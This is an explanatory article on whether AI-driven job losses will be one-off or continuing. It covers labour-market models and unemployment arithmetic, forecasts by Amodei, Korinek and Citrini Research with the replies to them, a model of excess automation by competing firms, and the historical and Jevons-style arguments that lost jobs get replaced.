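# AI and job losses: will automation continue, and what have "doomers" and "accelerationists" been said to believe about work?

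## What separates a one-off loss of jobs from a continuing one

Artificial intelligence (AI) has spread quickly through workplaces since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of employed adults in the United States used generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, for their jobs, according to survey figures in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). Some employers have cut staff and named AI as the reason. Economists, AI developers and commentators disagree about what these cuts mean for the years ahead.

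In much of the public argument about AI, critics call people who expect disaster "doomers", and people who want AI developed faster often go by "accelerationists". Readers can infer little from either label about what someone expects to happen to jobs. A separate question is whether the job losses seen so far suggest that more will follow, or only that firms are adjusting once to a new tool.

### One-off and sustained automation

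One-off automation causes a single round of job loss, after which machines take over no more tasks. With sustained automation, job loss continues because machines keep taking over tasks, including ones that did not exist when the technology arrived.

A one-off process can still last a long time. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models a technology that eventually takes over a fixed share of the work people do. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve: it starts slowly, speeds up as more firms switch, and slows again when few are left to switch. If ī is the fixed share of work and a(t) is the fraction of that share already automated at time t, the flow of workers losing their jobs is

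ī × κ × a(t) × (1 − a(t)),

where κ is the speed of adoption. The flow is largest when adoption is half complete, and then falls towards zero. A higher κ makes the peak taller and the whole process shorter, but leaves the total number of displaced workers unchanged. Levy Yeyati compares a path on which adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level with a path on which it takes 4.4 years. On the slow path, displacement peaks at about 2.6% of the workforce a year. On the fast path the same expression gives a peak of almost 9%.

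Sustained automation, in this notation, means that ī itself keeps rising. For the first several years an observer could not tell it from the one-off case, since both begin with job losses that grow from year to year. Even an accurate count of the jobs lost to date therefore cannot distinguish them. It would be more useful to know whether losses fade once the firms that can use the current tools have adopted them, and whether newer systems take over work that earlier ones could not do.

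Small losses are also hard to interpret. Esposito and Zhang simulate a single, permanent improvement in AI. In their model, existing businesses can cut labour costs immediately but need time to find customers for extra output, and new products take time to develop. If the improvement arrives all at once, paid hours of work fall by 4.6% immediately and recover after about three years. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, which they consider closer to the actual pace of adoption, hours never fall more than about 0.2% below their starting level. A dip that small would fall within the ordinary error of employment statistics, so a steady labour market is weak evidence about how much work AI is taking over.

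People often try to estimate how many jobs will eventually be lost from exposure, a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. Esposito and Zhang cite a well-known estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. These figures are not forecasts of job loss. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, point out that exposure, adoption by a firm, reassignment of a task to a machine and a change in employment are separate stages, and that a technology can stall at any of them. AI may be able to do a task but still cost a firm more than a person would, once the firm counts the cost of errors and supervision.

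Many more jobs can be exposed to AI than are likely to be automated. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) reports estimates by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that generative AI could influence 26 to 38% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean, while only 2 to 5% face a serious risk of automation. Exposure scores are also hard to use for judging whether automation will be one-off or sustained, because researchers score occupations against the abilities AI has now or the ones they expect it to have. If those abilities grow, older scores are a poor guide to how many jobs will eventually be automated.

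### Three effects on the demand for workers

Automating a task does not have a fixed effect on employment. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published a model of this in 2018, and in their 2019 article *Automation and New Tasks* they distinguish three effects that technology can have on the demand for labour. The economist Noah Smith applied these to AI in a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, and one of his examples, the familiar case of the travel agent, can illustrate all three.

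Booking websites took over a task from travel agents by letting travellers buy their own flights. The resulting fall in demand for agents is the displacement effect. Booking also became cheaper and easier. Some people travelled more, and others spent their savings on something else, so hotels, restaurants and other businesses had reason to hire. This is the productivity effect, in which cheaper production leads to more output and spending, and so raises demand for workers. The websites also needed designers, and web design had barely existed before. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for workers when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

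The productivity and reinstatement effects create jobs in different ways. The productivity effect raises demand for tasks that people already do and machines have not taken over, so it depends on such tasks remaining. The reinstatement effect adds new tasks for people, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework it always raises both the demand for labour and labour's share of national income. Displacement lowers that share. In principle, an economy could have a strong productivity effect and no reinstatement, and its output would then grow while the range of tasks people do shrank.

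The size of the productivity effect depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. An employer whose staff become twice as productive can sell twice as much or employ half as many people. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, illustrates this with a simulated labour market of 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems compete with people for openings. The arrival of AI raises unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when demand responds weakly to price, but by only 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when demand responds very strongly. AI ends up holding about a third of the jobs in both cases. Fofanah's parameters are stylised and the figures are not estimates for any real economy, but the difference between them is a good reason not to infer job loss from the amount of work machines do.

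Each of the three effects can be large while total employment hardly moves. In an invented example, booking websites eliminate 40,000 travel agents' jobs, extra travel and spending create 25,000 jobs elsewhere, and building and running the websites creates 15,000. Total employment is unchanged, but 40,000 people have lost their jobs, and many of the new jobs will go to other people in other towns. The total would also be unchanged if every number were ten times larger, so the American employment figures for 2026, which show no general fall, are compatible with very different amounts of displacement.

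Sustained automation therefore does not have to shrink employment. Machines could go on taking over tasks for decades while the other two effects kept pace, and long-run models of automation are largely about the conditions under which this would happen. Overlooking this possibility is the lump-of-labour fallacy, which assumes that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. Avoiding the fallacy does not guarantee a good outcome, because the amount of work can grow without limit and still go mostly to machines.

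### How job losses turn into unemployment

Even where new jobs match lost ones in number, people need time to move between them. A simple formula from labour economics shows how much that matters. Let s be the separation rate, the share of employed people who lose or leave a job each month, and f the job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who find one. The textbook by Mankiw and Scarth, from Macmillan, derives the result in a few lines. Let E be the number of people in work, U the number out of work and L = E + U the labour force. Unemployment holds steady when the number of people finding jobs equals the number losing them:

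fU = sE

Substituting L − U for E and dividing by L gives the steady-state unemployment rate, u = U/L:

u = s / (s + f)

If, for illustration, 1.5% of workers lose or leave their jobs each month (s) and 30% of unemployed people find one (f), the formula gives u = 0.015/0.315, or about 4.8%. In a labour force of 1,000, about 48 people are out of work, and each month about 14 people lose or leave a job while another 14 find one. The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) puts the usual American job-finding rate at 25 to 30%, so 30% is plausible.

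Now suppose that 5% of all jobs vanish in a single month. About 48 more people are out of work, and unemployment jumps to about 9.5%. What happens next follows from a month-by-month version of the same reasoning, which Shimer (2005), in *Reassessing the Ins and Outs of Unemployment*, also sets out. Next month's unemployed are this month's unemployed who did not find work, plus the employed who lost it:

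next month's u = (1 − f) × u + s × (1 − u)

In the first month after the shock, about 29 of the 95 unemployed people find jobs and about 14 others lose theirs, so unemployment falls to 8.0%. The gap between unemployment and 4.8% shrinks by s + f, or 31.5%, every month. Unemployment is 7.0% after two months and 6.3% after three. After six months, it is about half a point above its level before the shock. On these assumptions, even a very large one-off loss mostly disappears from the unemployment rate within half a year.

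When job losses continue, unemployment settles at a new level instead of returning to the old one. For example, if a further 0.3% of jobs disappear every month on top of ordinary turnover, s rises to 1.8%. The table shows where unemployment settles for several combinations.

| Case | s | f | Unemployment settles near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5% | 30% | 4.8% |
| One-off loss of 5% of jobs | 1.5% | 30% | 4.8%, after a jump to 9.5% |
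| Continuing loss of 0.3% a month | 1.8% | 30% | 5.7% |
| Job finding halves, no extra loss | 1.5% | 15% | 9.1% |
| Continuing loss, and job finding halves | 1.8% | 15% | 10.7% |

The continuing loss removes as many jobs as the one-off shock in about 17 months, and then carries on. Still, it adds less than a percentage point to the unemployment rate if people find new work as fast as before. Halving the job-finding rate raises unemployment far more, with or without the extra losses. The rate at which people get back into work matters at least as much as the number of jobs lost, so a forecast needs to include both.

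The phrase "as fast as before" implies a lot of hiring. For f to stay at 30% after the one-off shock, employers must hire about 29 people in the following month where they used to hire 14. For it to stay there during a continuing loss, new jobs must keep replacing the ones that go. The formula does not show where those jobs come from. They have to come from the productivity and reinstatement effects, and if those effects fail, f falls. In the extreme case, if nothing replaces the 0.3% of jobs lost each month, unemployment never settles at a new level. It rises by more than three points in the first year and keeps rising.

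The unemployment rate is also a limited measure of turnover, because it depends only on the ratio of s to f. The Mankiw and Scarth textbook uses s = 1% and f = 20% in its example and gets the same 4.8%. The speed of recovery depends on the sum of the two rates, so two economies with the same unemployment rate can recover from the same shock at considerably different speeds. With the textbook's rates, the excess after a 5% shock would shrink by 21% a month and would still be about 1.2 points after six months.

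The formula fits US data well. The Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 since 2018 between official unemployment and s/(s + f), calculated from its own estimates of the two rates. Changes in job finding have usually affected unemployment more than changes in separations. Shimer's 2012 paper attributes three-quarters of the movement in US unemployment since 1948 to job finding. The job-finding rate, f, has nearly halved before. The San Francisco Fed finds that it fell by 45% between the end of 2006 and the end of 2009, when unemployment rose from 4.4% to 9.9%. A deep recession caused that fall. Whether AI could cause a comparable one is disputed, and the milder decline in job finding since early 2023 has several possible explanations besides AI.

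### What the formula leaves out

The simple version assumes that nobody enters or leaves the labour force, but many people do both. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so someone who stops looking lowers the unemployment rate without having found a job. According to the San Francisco Fed, about two-thirds of the Americans who go from not working to working in a typical month were not counted as unemployed beforehand. Shimer found that ignoring such movements in past business cycles changes the level of the rates but hardly affects their ups and downs. That offers some reassurance about ordinary recessions, but less about automation, because the jobs people trained for may not come back.

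Levy Yeyati's model deals with this case. Displaced workers need retraining, and the supply of instructors, course places and advice can grow only gradually. When many people lose their jobs at once, the queue lengthens, each person's chance of completing the move in a given month falls, and more of them leave the labour force for good, through disability benefits or early retirement. Levy Yeyati sets the model so that 8% of displaced workers leave permanently on the slow adoption path. On the fast path, with the same total number of jobs automated, 26% do. At the peak of the slow path, one additional displaced worker costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings in total. These magnitudes depend on an assumed retraining capacity, which nobody has measured for AI. The mechanism is still plausible, and it means that one-off automation can do permanent harm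 if it happens fast enough, and that the worked example, which assumes a constant job-finding rate, understates the harm from large, sudden shocks.

The formula also leaves out wages. It counts a person who loses a well-paid job and finds a badly paid one as fully recovered. A person who moves directly from one job to another does not affect the unemployment rate, as the Dallas Fed noted in May 2026. If pay falls readily when demand for labour falls, automation may reduce pay more than employment. In Esposito and Zhang's simulation of a sudden improvement in AI, real wages drop by 9.2% at first, which partly explains why hours of work recover in as little as three years. Employment figures alone would greatly understate the harm to workers in that simulation.

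Finally, the formula only partly captures the effect of reduced hiring. A firm can shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who retire or resign. This lowers unemployed people's chance of finding work, which the formula includes through f. But the formula leaves out school-leavers who would otherwise have found a first job, because they have no job to be separated from and the formula assumes a fixed labour force.

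Fofanah's simulation separates openings that go to AI from layoffs. When AI costs 70% of the human wage, its arrival leaves about 12 fewer of the 300 people in work. Fofanah attributes 7 of those losses to dismissals and 5 to openings that went to AI. When AI costs the same as a person, firms dismiss no one because they have no reason to. Unemployment still rises by 9.2 points, more than in the cheaper case, because AI systems keep filling vacancies and firms have no cost savings to use for expansion. The simulation holds wages fixed, which rules out one way a real labour market might adjust. It also produces a pattern unlike the quick recovery in the worked example. In the cheaper case, the AI systems enter the market only once. The gap in unemployment peaks at 9.1 points, narrows to 2.9 as people find other jobs, then widens to 4.5 by the end of the run, with AI still competing for each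 new opening.

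## The case that displacement is the main effect and will continue

To expect continuing job losses, a person has to believe more than that AI is good at office work. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, breaks the view of people it calls "the alarmed" into three premises:

1. In ten years or less, AI will be capable of nearly all the work in most white-collar professions.
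2. Employers will prefer it to people and will lay off large numbers of staff.
3. New jobs will not make up for the ones that go.

To show what AI can do, Tawil cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which take a person seven hours on average. Expert judges compared the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, with a person's on 220 of these tasks, and rated the model's work as good or better 83% of the time. AI did much worse on longer assignments that month. The best system matched a human professional on about 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, each of which takes a person several days.

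The argument for quick adoption is mostly about cost. An AI system works at any hour, and the employer pays no payroll tax or health insurance for it. Tawil notes that top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, so law firms have a strong incentive to automate what they can. A firm may keep its senior lawyers and still hire far fewer juniors.

The premise about new jobs has a weak and a strong version. Tawil illustrates the weak one with a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service kiosks and one attendant. Shoppers do not buy more groceries because of the kiosks, so three jobs disappear and nothing replaces them. These losses are permanent, but they stop once every shop has kiosks. In the strong version, AI can also learn to do whatever new jobs appear. Losses then continue, because the reinstatement effect fails once people are no longer better than machines at the new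 tasks.

Without the strong version, capable AI and quick adoption would cause a large one-off loss of jobs. In 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made a forecast of this kind, expecting the number of white-collar workers to drop within two to five years even if AI progress stalled (Fortune, 2025).

### Amodei's forecast and his reasons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast in May 2025, when he told Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025) that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise the unemployment rate to between 10% and 20%. He described a possible future in which the economy grows by 10% a year while a fifth of people have no job. In Axios' account, employers would first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then substitute AI for existing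 staff.

The forecast job losses would not by themselves raise unemployment to the forecast level. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank critical of the forecast, puts entry-level white-collar jobs at less than 15% of the American labour force in *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026). Losing half of those jobs would affect at most 7.5% of the labour force, or nearly 13 million people out of about 170 million. Spread over five years, these losses would raise the monthly separation rate in the earlier worked example from 1.5% to about 1.6%. If 30% of unemployed people still found work each month, unemployment would settle just above 5%. Even if all the losses came in one year, it would stay below 7%.

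Unemployment would reach 10% on the five-year path only if the job-finding rate halved, to about 15%, and 20% only if the rate fell below 7%. So unless the losses spread well beyond entry-level jobs, most of the unemployment in Amodei's forecast would have to come from people failing to find new work.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei accepts the usual history of automation in farming. Machines first made farmers better at parts of their job, then took over some parts completely, which left farmers free to do more of the rest. When machines finally did almost everything, farm employment collapsed and people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei thinks AI could follow the same course but would "bet pretty strongly against it", for four reasons.

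One argument for displacement is the speed of AI progress. In two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. Amodei says speed alone does not stop a labour market from eventually recovering, but it makes the transition more painful. That is compatible with a severe one-off loss of jobs.

Another argument for continued displacement is that AI is disrupting several fields at once. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so workers could move to the other two fields if a technology disrupted only one. Amodei adds that because AI increasingly matches the full range of human mental abilities, it will also be good at the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones. If that is right, job losses will continue.

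Another reason is that the smaller the share of a job people still do, the more demand must grow to keep them employed. Someone still has to load material into a machine that makes widgets, but if loading takes 1% of the effort of making widgets by hand, one worker can supply a hundred times as many, and employment holds up only if customers buy that many more. In general, if people still do a share h of a job, customers must buy 1/h times as much as before, which is ten times as much when h is 10%. Amodei argues that AI will take over even the remaining tasks, because developers look for each model's weaknesses and train the next one to overcome them. Once h reaches zero, extra demand creates no work for people in that job.

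Finally, Amodei expects AI to overtake less able workers first, in many occupations at once. Retraining can teach someone a new skill, but it helps much less if their general ability is below the machine's. Amodei fears that these people could become an unemployed or very poorly paid "underclass".

Amodei also answers several objections. He agrees that many firms will adopt AI slowly, but thinks this will only delay job losses, since start-ups with few employees can displace the slow firms. He thinks people may be able to turn to physical work until AI speeds up the development of robots. He is less sure about jobs in which customers want a human, but doubts there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone. Some economists expect people to keep working even if AI is better at everything, by specialising in the tasks where AI's advantage over them is smallest. Amodei replies that when AI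 is thousands of times more productive, the trouble of dealing with people could outweigh the benefit, and wages could be very low anyway.

Amodei's best evidence comes from programming, much of it at a company that builds AI, and other office work may not follow the same pattern. The claim that gaps close within months is also stronger for some weaknesses than for others. Image generators stopped drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers. But Tawil reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found only modest gains in reliability over nearly two years in which capability improved rapidly. As long as a system makes occasional serious errors, someone has to check its work.

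The forecast period runs until 2030, so the data cannot yet show whether the forecast is right. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found in July that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Amodei's public tone had softened by then, as Lichtenberg (2026) described in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*.

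### "Nothing to switch to"

The economist Anton Korinek makes a similar argument about new jobs but, unlike Amodei, gives no dates. In an interview for Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, he said that even if people invent new jobs, intelligent machines will learn them and do them more efficiently than people can. Displaced workers would then have "nothing to switch to". In the travel agent example, booking websites would still need designing, but if AI could do that from the start, the work would create no jobs for people.

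Korinek allows that people might keep an advantage in some niches, but wages there could still fall below what a person can live on if AI labour is much cheaper. Korinek, as quoted by Tawil, makes the larger claim conditional on achieving artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially any mental work). The argument describes where the economy would end up and gives no date for it.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, relies on a weaker assumption than Korinek. Leicht worries that AI may end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs", by picking up skills faster than displaced workers can retrain. Suppose a paralegal loses her job and starts a two-year course in regulatory compliance. If AI learns junior compliance work in eighteen months, she graduates into a field that has stopped hiring, even though there is plenty of other work AI still can't do. Because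 this problem depends on AI improving faster than workers retrain, it could last for some years and then ease if progress slowed, whereas the problem Korinek describes would not.

Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, objects to how other economists model AI. Goldman Sachs, for example, expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust. Such forecasts often treat AI as a single shock, like electricity, that the economy gradually absorbs. Cunningham points out that AI systems have kept improving rapidly across many kinds of mental work, "and we don't know where the ceiling is".

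The objection also applies to Esposito and Zhang's simulation, in which hours of work recover about three years after one sudden improvement in AI. If another large improvement arrives every year, each new loss begins before the labour market has recovered from the last. Cunningham's point is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of a small effect, but it doesn't show that the effect will be large, since progress could also slow down.

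### The feedback loop and the Citrini scenario

Some people expect AI layoffs to cause further layoffs, even in jobs that AI cannot do. In February 2026 Andrew Yang, a former American presidential candidate, predicted that millions of white-collar workers would lose their jobs within 12 to 18 months. He warned that dry cleaners, hairdressers and restaurants would then lose customers (Fortune, 2026).

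The same month, the investment research firm Citrini Research built a detailed scenario around this idea in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), written with the investor Alap Shah. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38% from its peak. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", and the piece gives no probability for any of these events.

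Citrini Research describes a loop with "no natural brake". It starts when AI improves and companies lay off white-collar staff. The companies spend part of the savings on more AI, while the laid-off workers spend less in shops and restaurants. Businesses that sell to consumers then sell less, and protect their profits by replacing more of their own staff.

Citrini Research argues that companies with falling sales would still have a strong reason to replace employees with AI, because doing so can lower their total costs. In its hypothetical example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

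In the scenario, the damage then spreads through spending, wages and credit. The highest-earning tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, so Citrini Research assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3 to 4%. A product manager who earned $180,000 becomes an Uber driver on $45,000, and as many others make similar moves, pay falls for existing drivers. Software companies default on their loans, and lenders begin to doubt whether well-paid professionals can repay their mortgages.

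Share prices fell that week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Several economists and analysts published replies within days.

The most detailed response to Citrini Research came from Frank Flight of Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm. Flight argues that if the economy produces more, national accounting rules mean that consumers, businesses, government or foreigners must be buying more, and that the owners of AI will spend, invest or pay tax on at least part of their profits. Flight also describes a constraint on automation that Citrini Research left out. Replacing office workers on a large scale would require far more computing power, and the extra demand would raise its price. Firms would keep workers who cost less than the computing needed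 to replace them.

The accounting argument shows that output cannot rise while total spending falls, but the Citrini scenario does not require that. In the scenario, heavy investment in AI keeps output growing at first while consumers struggle, and by the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession, with output and spending falling together. A stronger objection to the scenario is Flight's list of what a lasting collapse in demand would require: a sharp acceleration in adoption, AI replacing nearly all labour, no government response, little investment of profits, and unlimited growth in computing power.

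Other replies focused on prices. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, complains that the scenario "freezes the economy at step one", with workers losing income but nobody benefiting from the lower price of the services they used to provide. *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, answers "No", arguing that rapid progress would give people remarkable new things to buy.

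Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, separates the claim about which jobs AI will take from the claim that this will crash the economy. He takes no position on the jobs but thinks a crash is unlikely, and complains that readers cannot tell why Citrini Research expects one because its post has no explicit economic model. Most of the other replies also criticize the crash prediction more strongly than the predicted job losses, because machines could produce most of what the rich owners of AI buy.

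A partial defence of the scenario is that a milder outcome is possible, in which workers do badly for decades in a growing economy without any spiral. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period of early industrialisation in which British output per person rose while wages stagnated.

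### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model to examine whether sensible companies would hold back from layoffs if those layoffs destroy the customers every company needs. In the model, N identical firms sell to the same customers, and each decides what fraction of its jobs to automate. Every firm can see exactly how layoffs reduce spending.

The settings from one of the paper's illustrations, scaled to a wage of $100, show how the model works. An industry has seven firms. AI does a job for $30, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through new work or benefits, so is $70 worse off. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automated the job loses only $5.

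Each job is also harder to automate than the last. Fitting AI to the next job costs a firm $35 when it has automated 35% of its jobs, and $65 when it has automated 65%. Before this cost, a firm acting for its own profit gains $70 − $5 = $65 from each job it automates, so it continues until it has automated 65%. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 of lost sales, gain $70 − $35 = $35 from each job, and stop at 35%.

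In the paper's notation, s is the saving per job, ℓ the sales lost to the whole industry and k the rate at which fitting costs rise. Each firm chooses (s − ℓ/N)/k, while (s − ℓ)/k would maximise their joint profit. The difference is

ℓ × (1 − 1/N) / k,

which is 30 percentage points here. It grows with the number of firms, because each then bears a smaller part of the damage it does.

The next table shows why a firm cannot protect itself by choosing not to automate. It gives the change in one firm's profit per original job, compared with its profit if no firm automated.

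| | Other six automate 35% | Other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +$6.1 | −$2.9 |
| This firm automates 65% | +$10.6 | +$1.6 |

Each firm makes more profit by automating 65% than 35%, whatever the others do, so they all automate 65%. Each then makes $1.6, but would have made $6.1 if all had stopped at 35%. Workers also lose, with an income per original job of $54.5 instead of $75.5. An agreement to stop at 35% would need enforcement to hold, because any firm that broke it would raise its profit from $6.1 to $10.6.

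A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, does not change this choice. It gives people more to spend, which raises every firm's sales by the same amount. If that amount were $4 per original job, every figure in the table would rise by $4, and automating 65% would still be more profitable in both columns. A tax on capital income takes the same percentage of profit whichever option a firm picks, so a 25% tax would shrink the advantage of automating more by a quarter but would not reverse it.

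Both policies could still help people who lose their jobs, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against judging every kind of basic income by their result. Payments that go only to displaced workers reduce the problem because they replace lost spending. The policy that removes it completely in the basic model is a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates that job. Here the tax is $30, which lowers the gain from automating a job from $65 to $35 and brings each firm back to 35%.

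The model supports less of the feedback-loop story than the paper's title might suggest. When rivals automate, a firm's sales fall, but its best choice is still to automate 65% of jobs. Weaker sales therefore do not lead firms to automate more, which is the step that sustains Citrini Research's loop. The model also covers only one period, so it can explain why one round of layoffs might go too far, but not why another would follow. The trap accounts for only 30 percentage points of the 65%, since the firms would automate 35% of jobs even if they cooperated perfectly.

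In the basic model, the industry always produces and sells the same quantity, so when spending falls, only prices fall. Customers get the same goods for less money, which is part of what Albrecht accuses Citrini Research of ignoring. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure the losses in money. In an extension where AI also raises output, they acknowledge that this measure understates what people can buy.

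The result holds only if firms compete, workers do not recover all their lost income, and owners spend a smaller share of their income on the industry's products than workers do. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales, so it would not automate too much. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half, excess automation in the example would fall from 30 percentage points to about 26, and it would disappear only if they spent all their profits there. Falling wages would also reduce the excess but not eliminate it.

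Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider their single-industry model conservative because it leaves out the sales that other industries lose when one industry lays off workers. But it also leaves out that the $30 paid for AI and the owners' profits can be spent elsewhere in the economy, as Flight argued against Citrini Research. Which omission matters more is an empirical question. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology would normally raise profits. They accept that displacement is not yet large enough for this to show.

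Whether firms automate too much depends largely on how much of their lost pay displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it, the excess automation disappears. If they move to better-paid jobs, each layoff eventually adds to spending, and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely in the near term, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, but they accept that earlier technologies often led, in the end, to better-paid work.

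## The case that lost jobs are replaced, as after earlier technologies

Earlier technologies put many people out of work without leaving a permanent shortage of jobs, and optimists expect AI to do the same. They think each wave of losses will end because people's wants have no fixed limit. On this view, rising productivity keeps increasing demand, and workers move to jobs providing what machines still cannot.

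David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this case in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, published in May 2026. He accuses the people he calls "doomers" of the lump-of-labour fallacy. His main evidence is historical. Farming's share of American employment fell from roughly a third in the early 20th century to about 2% by 2017, while farm output almost tripled and the workers found other jobs. After electronic spreadsheets arrived, the country lost about 1 million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, so it has a financial interest in calming fears about jobs.

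History alone does not explain where people would work if AI made knowledge cheap, a question the journalist Ezra Klein takes up in his May 2026 essay *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*. He draws on the economist Alex Imas, who argues that something is always scarce and that human contact will be scarce next. As people get richer, they spend more on things in which the human element matters, such as a tutor who knows their children. Home espresso machines are common, yet there are more baristas than ever. If Imas is right, people will do much of the new work because customers will be paying partly for human contact.

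### The Jevons argument

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. They made power cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that the extra demand outweighed the coal saved. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, makes the same argument about labour. He expects cheaper legal, consulting and financial services to attract enough new business that these fields employ more people, according to *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026).

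This happens only if demand grows enough. Suppose the accountants in a city prepare 10,000 sets of accounts a year, at 20 hours each, for a total of 200,000 hours, or 100 full-time jobs of 2,000 hours. A set costs the client $1,000, of which $600 pays for labour and $400 covers other costs such as rent and software. AI then halves the labour to 10 hours a set. If AI costs almost nothing and firms pass on the whole saving, the price falls to $700.

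| | Sets sold | Hours per set | Jobs | Clients' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 20 | 100 | $10.0 million |
| With AI, demand responds strongly | 25,000 | 10 | 125 | $17.5 million |
| With AI, demand responds weakly | 13,000 | 10 | 65 | $9.1 million |

Under the 1/h rule from Amodei's widget example, sales must double to keep the original 100 jobs, even though the price has fallen by only 30%. Jobs grow only if sales more than double, which is the Jevons condition in this case. Clients buy more accounts in both cases with AI, so use of a service can grow without more people working in it.

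The example also shows why jobs lost in one field can reappear in another. When demand responds weakly, accountants' total pay falls by $2.1 million. Clients keep $0.9 million of that to spend on other things, and the other $1.2 million goes to rent, software and other costs of the extra accounts. Either sum could pay for jobs in other fields. When demand responds strongly, clients spend $7.5 million more on accounts. Part of that may come out of other purchases, so the 25 extra jobs may not all be a net gain.

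Farming did not meet the Jevons condition. Output almost tripled, but labour per unit fell by a much larger factor, so the replacement jobs had to come from other industries. George concedes in a footnote that demand for some goods runs out, as few households want a third car, but finds it absurd to think that demand for "cognition" is near its limit. The labour economist David Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, describes demand for healthcare, education and computer code as almost limitless, but accepts that rapid productivity growth will reduce employment in other fields.

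Accounting is a mixed case. Klein reports that the number of accountants quadrupled in the 40 years after the first electronic spreadsheet appeared in 1979. But Angelo points out that the growth went to a smaller number of highly skilled accountants, not to the bookkeepers displaced by software. A profession can satisfy the Jevons condition as a whole even if many of its former workers lose out.

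### Tasks, purposes and expertise

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, argued in July 2026 that people who predict mass job losses confuse a job with its tasks, and that AI can automate many of those tasks without removing the job's purpose. His example was radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*, reports that the number of practising American radiologists grew by about 12% between 2010 and 2022. Radiologists also consult other doctors and perform procedures, and Huang says hospitals have a large backlog of patients. He expects the same for software engineers, because companies have far more ideas than programmers to carry them out.

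The distinction is most reassuring when a job includes many tasks besides the automated one and customers want more of the work. It is less reassuring for someone whose job is almost entirely one task. Photo processors, for example, lost almost 60% of their jobs in the five years after digital photography reached their trade, according to Goldman Sachs research described by 赵 in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*.

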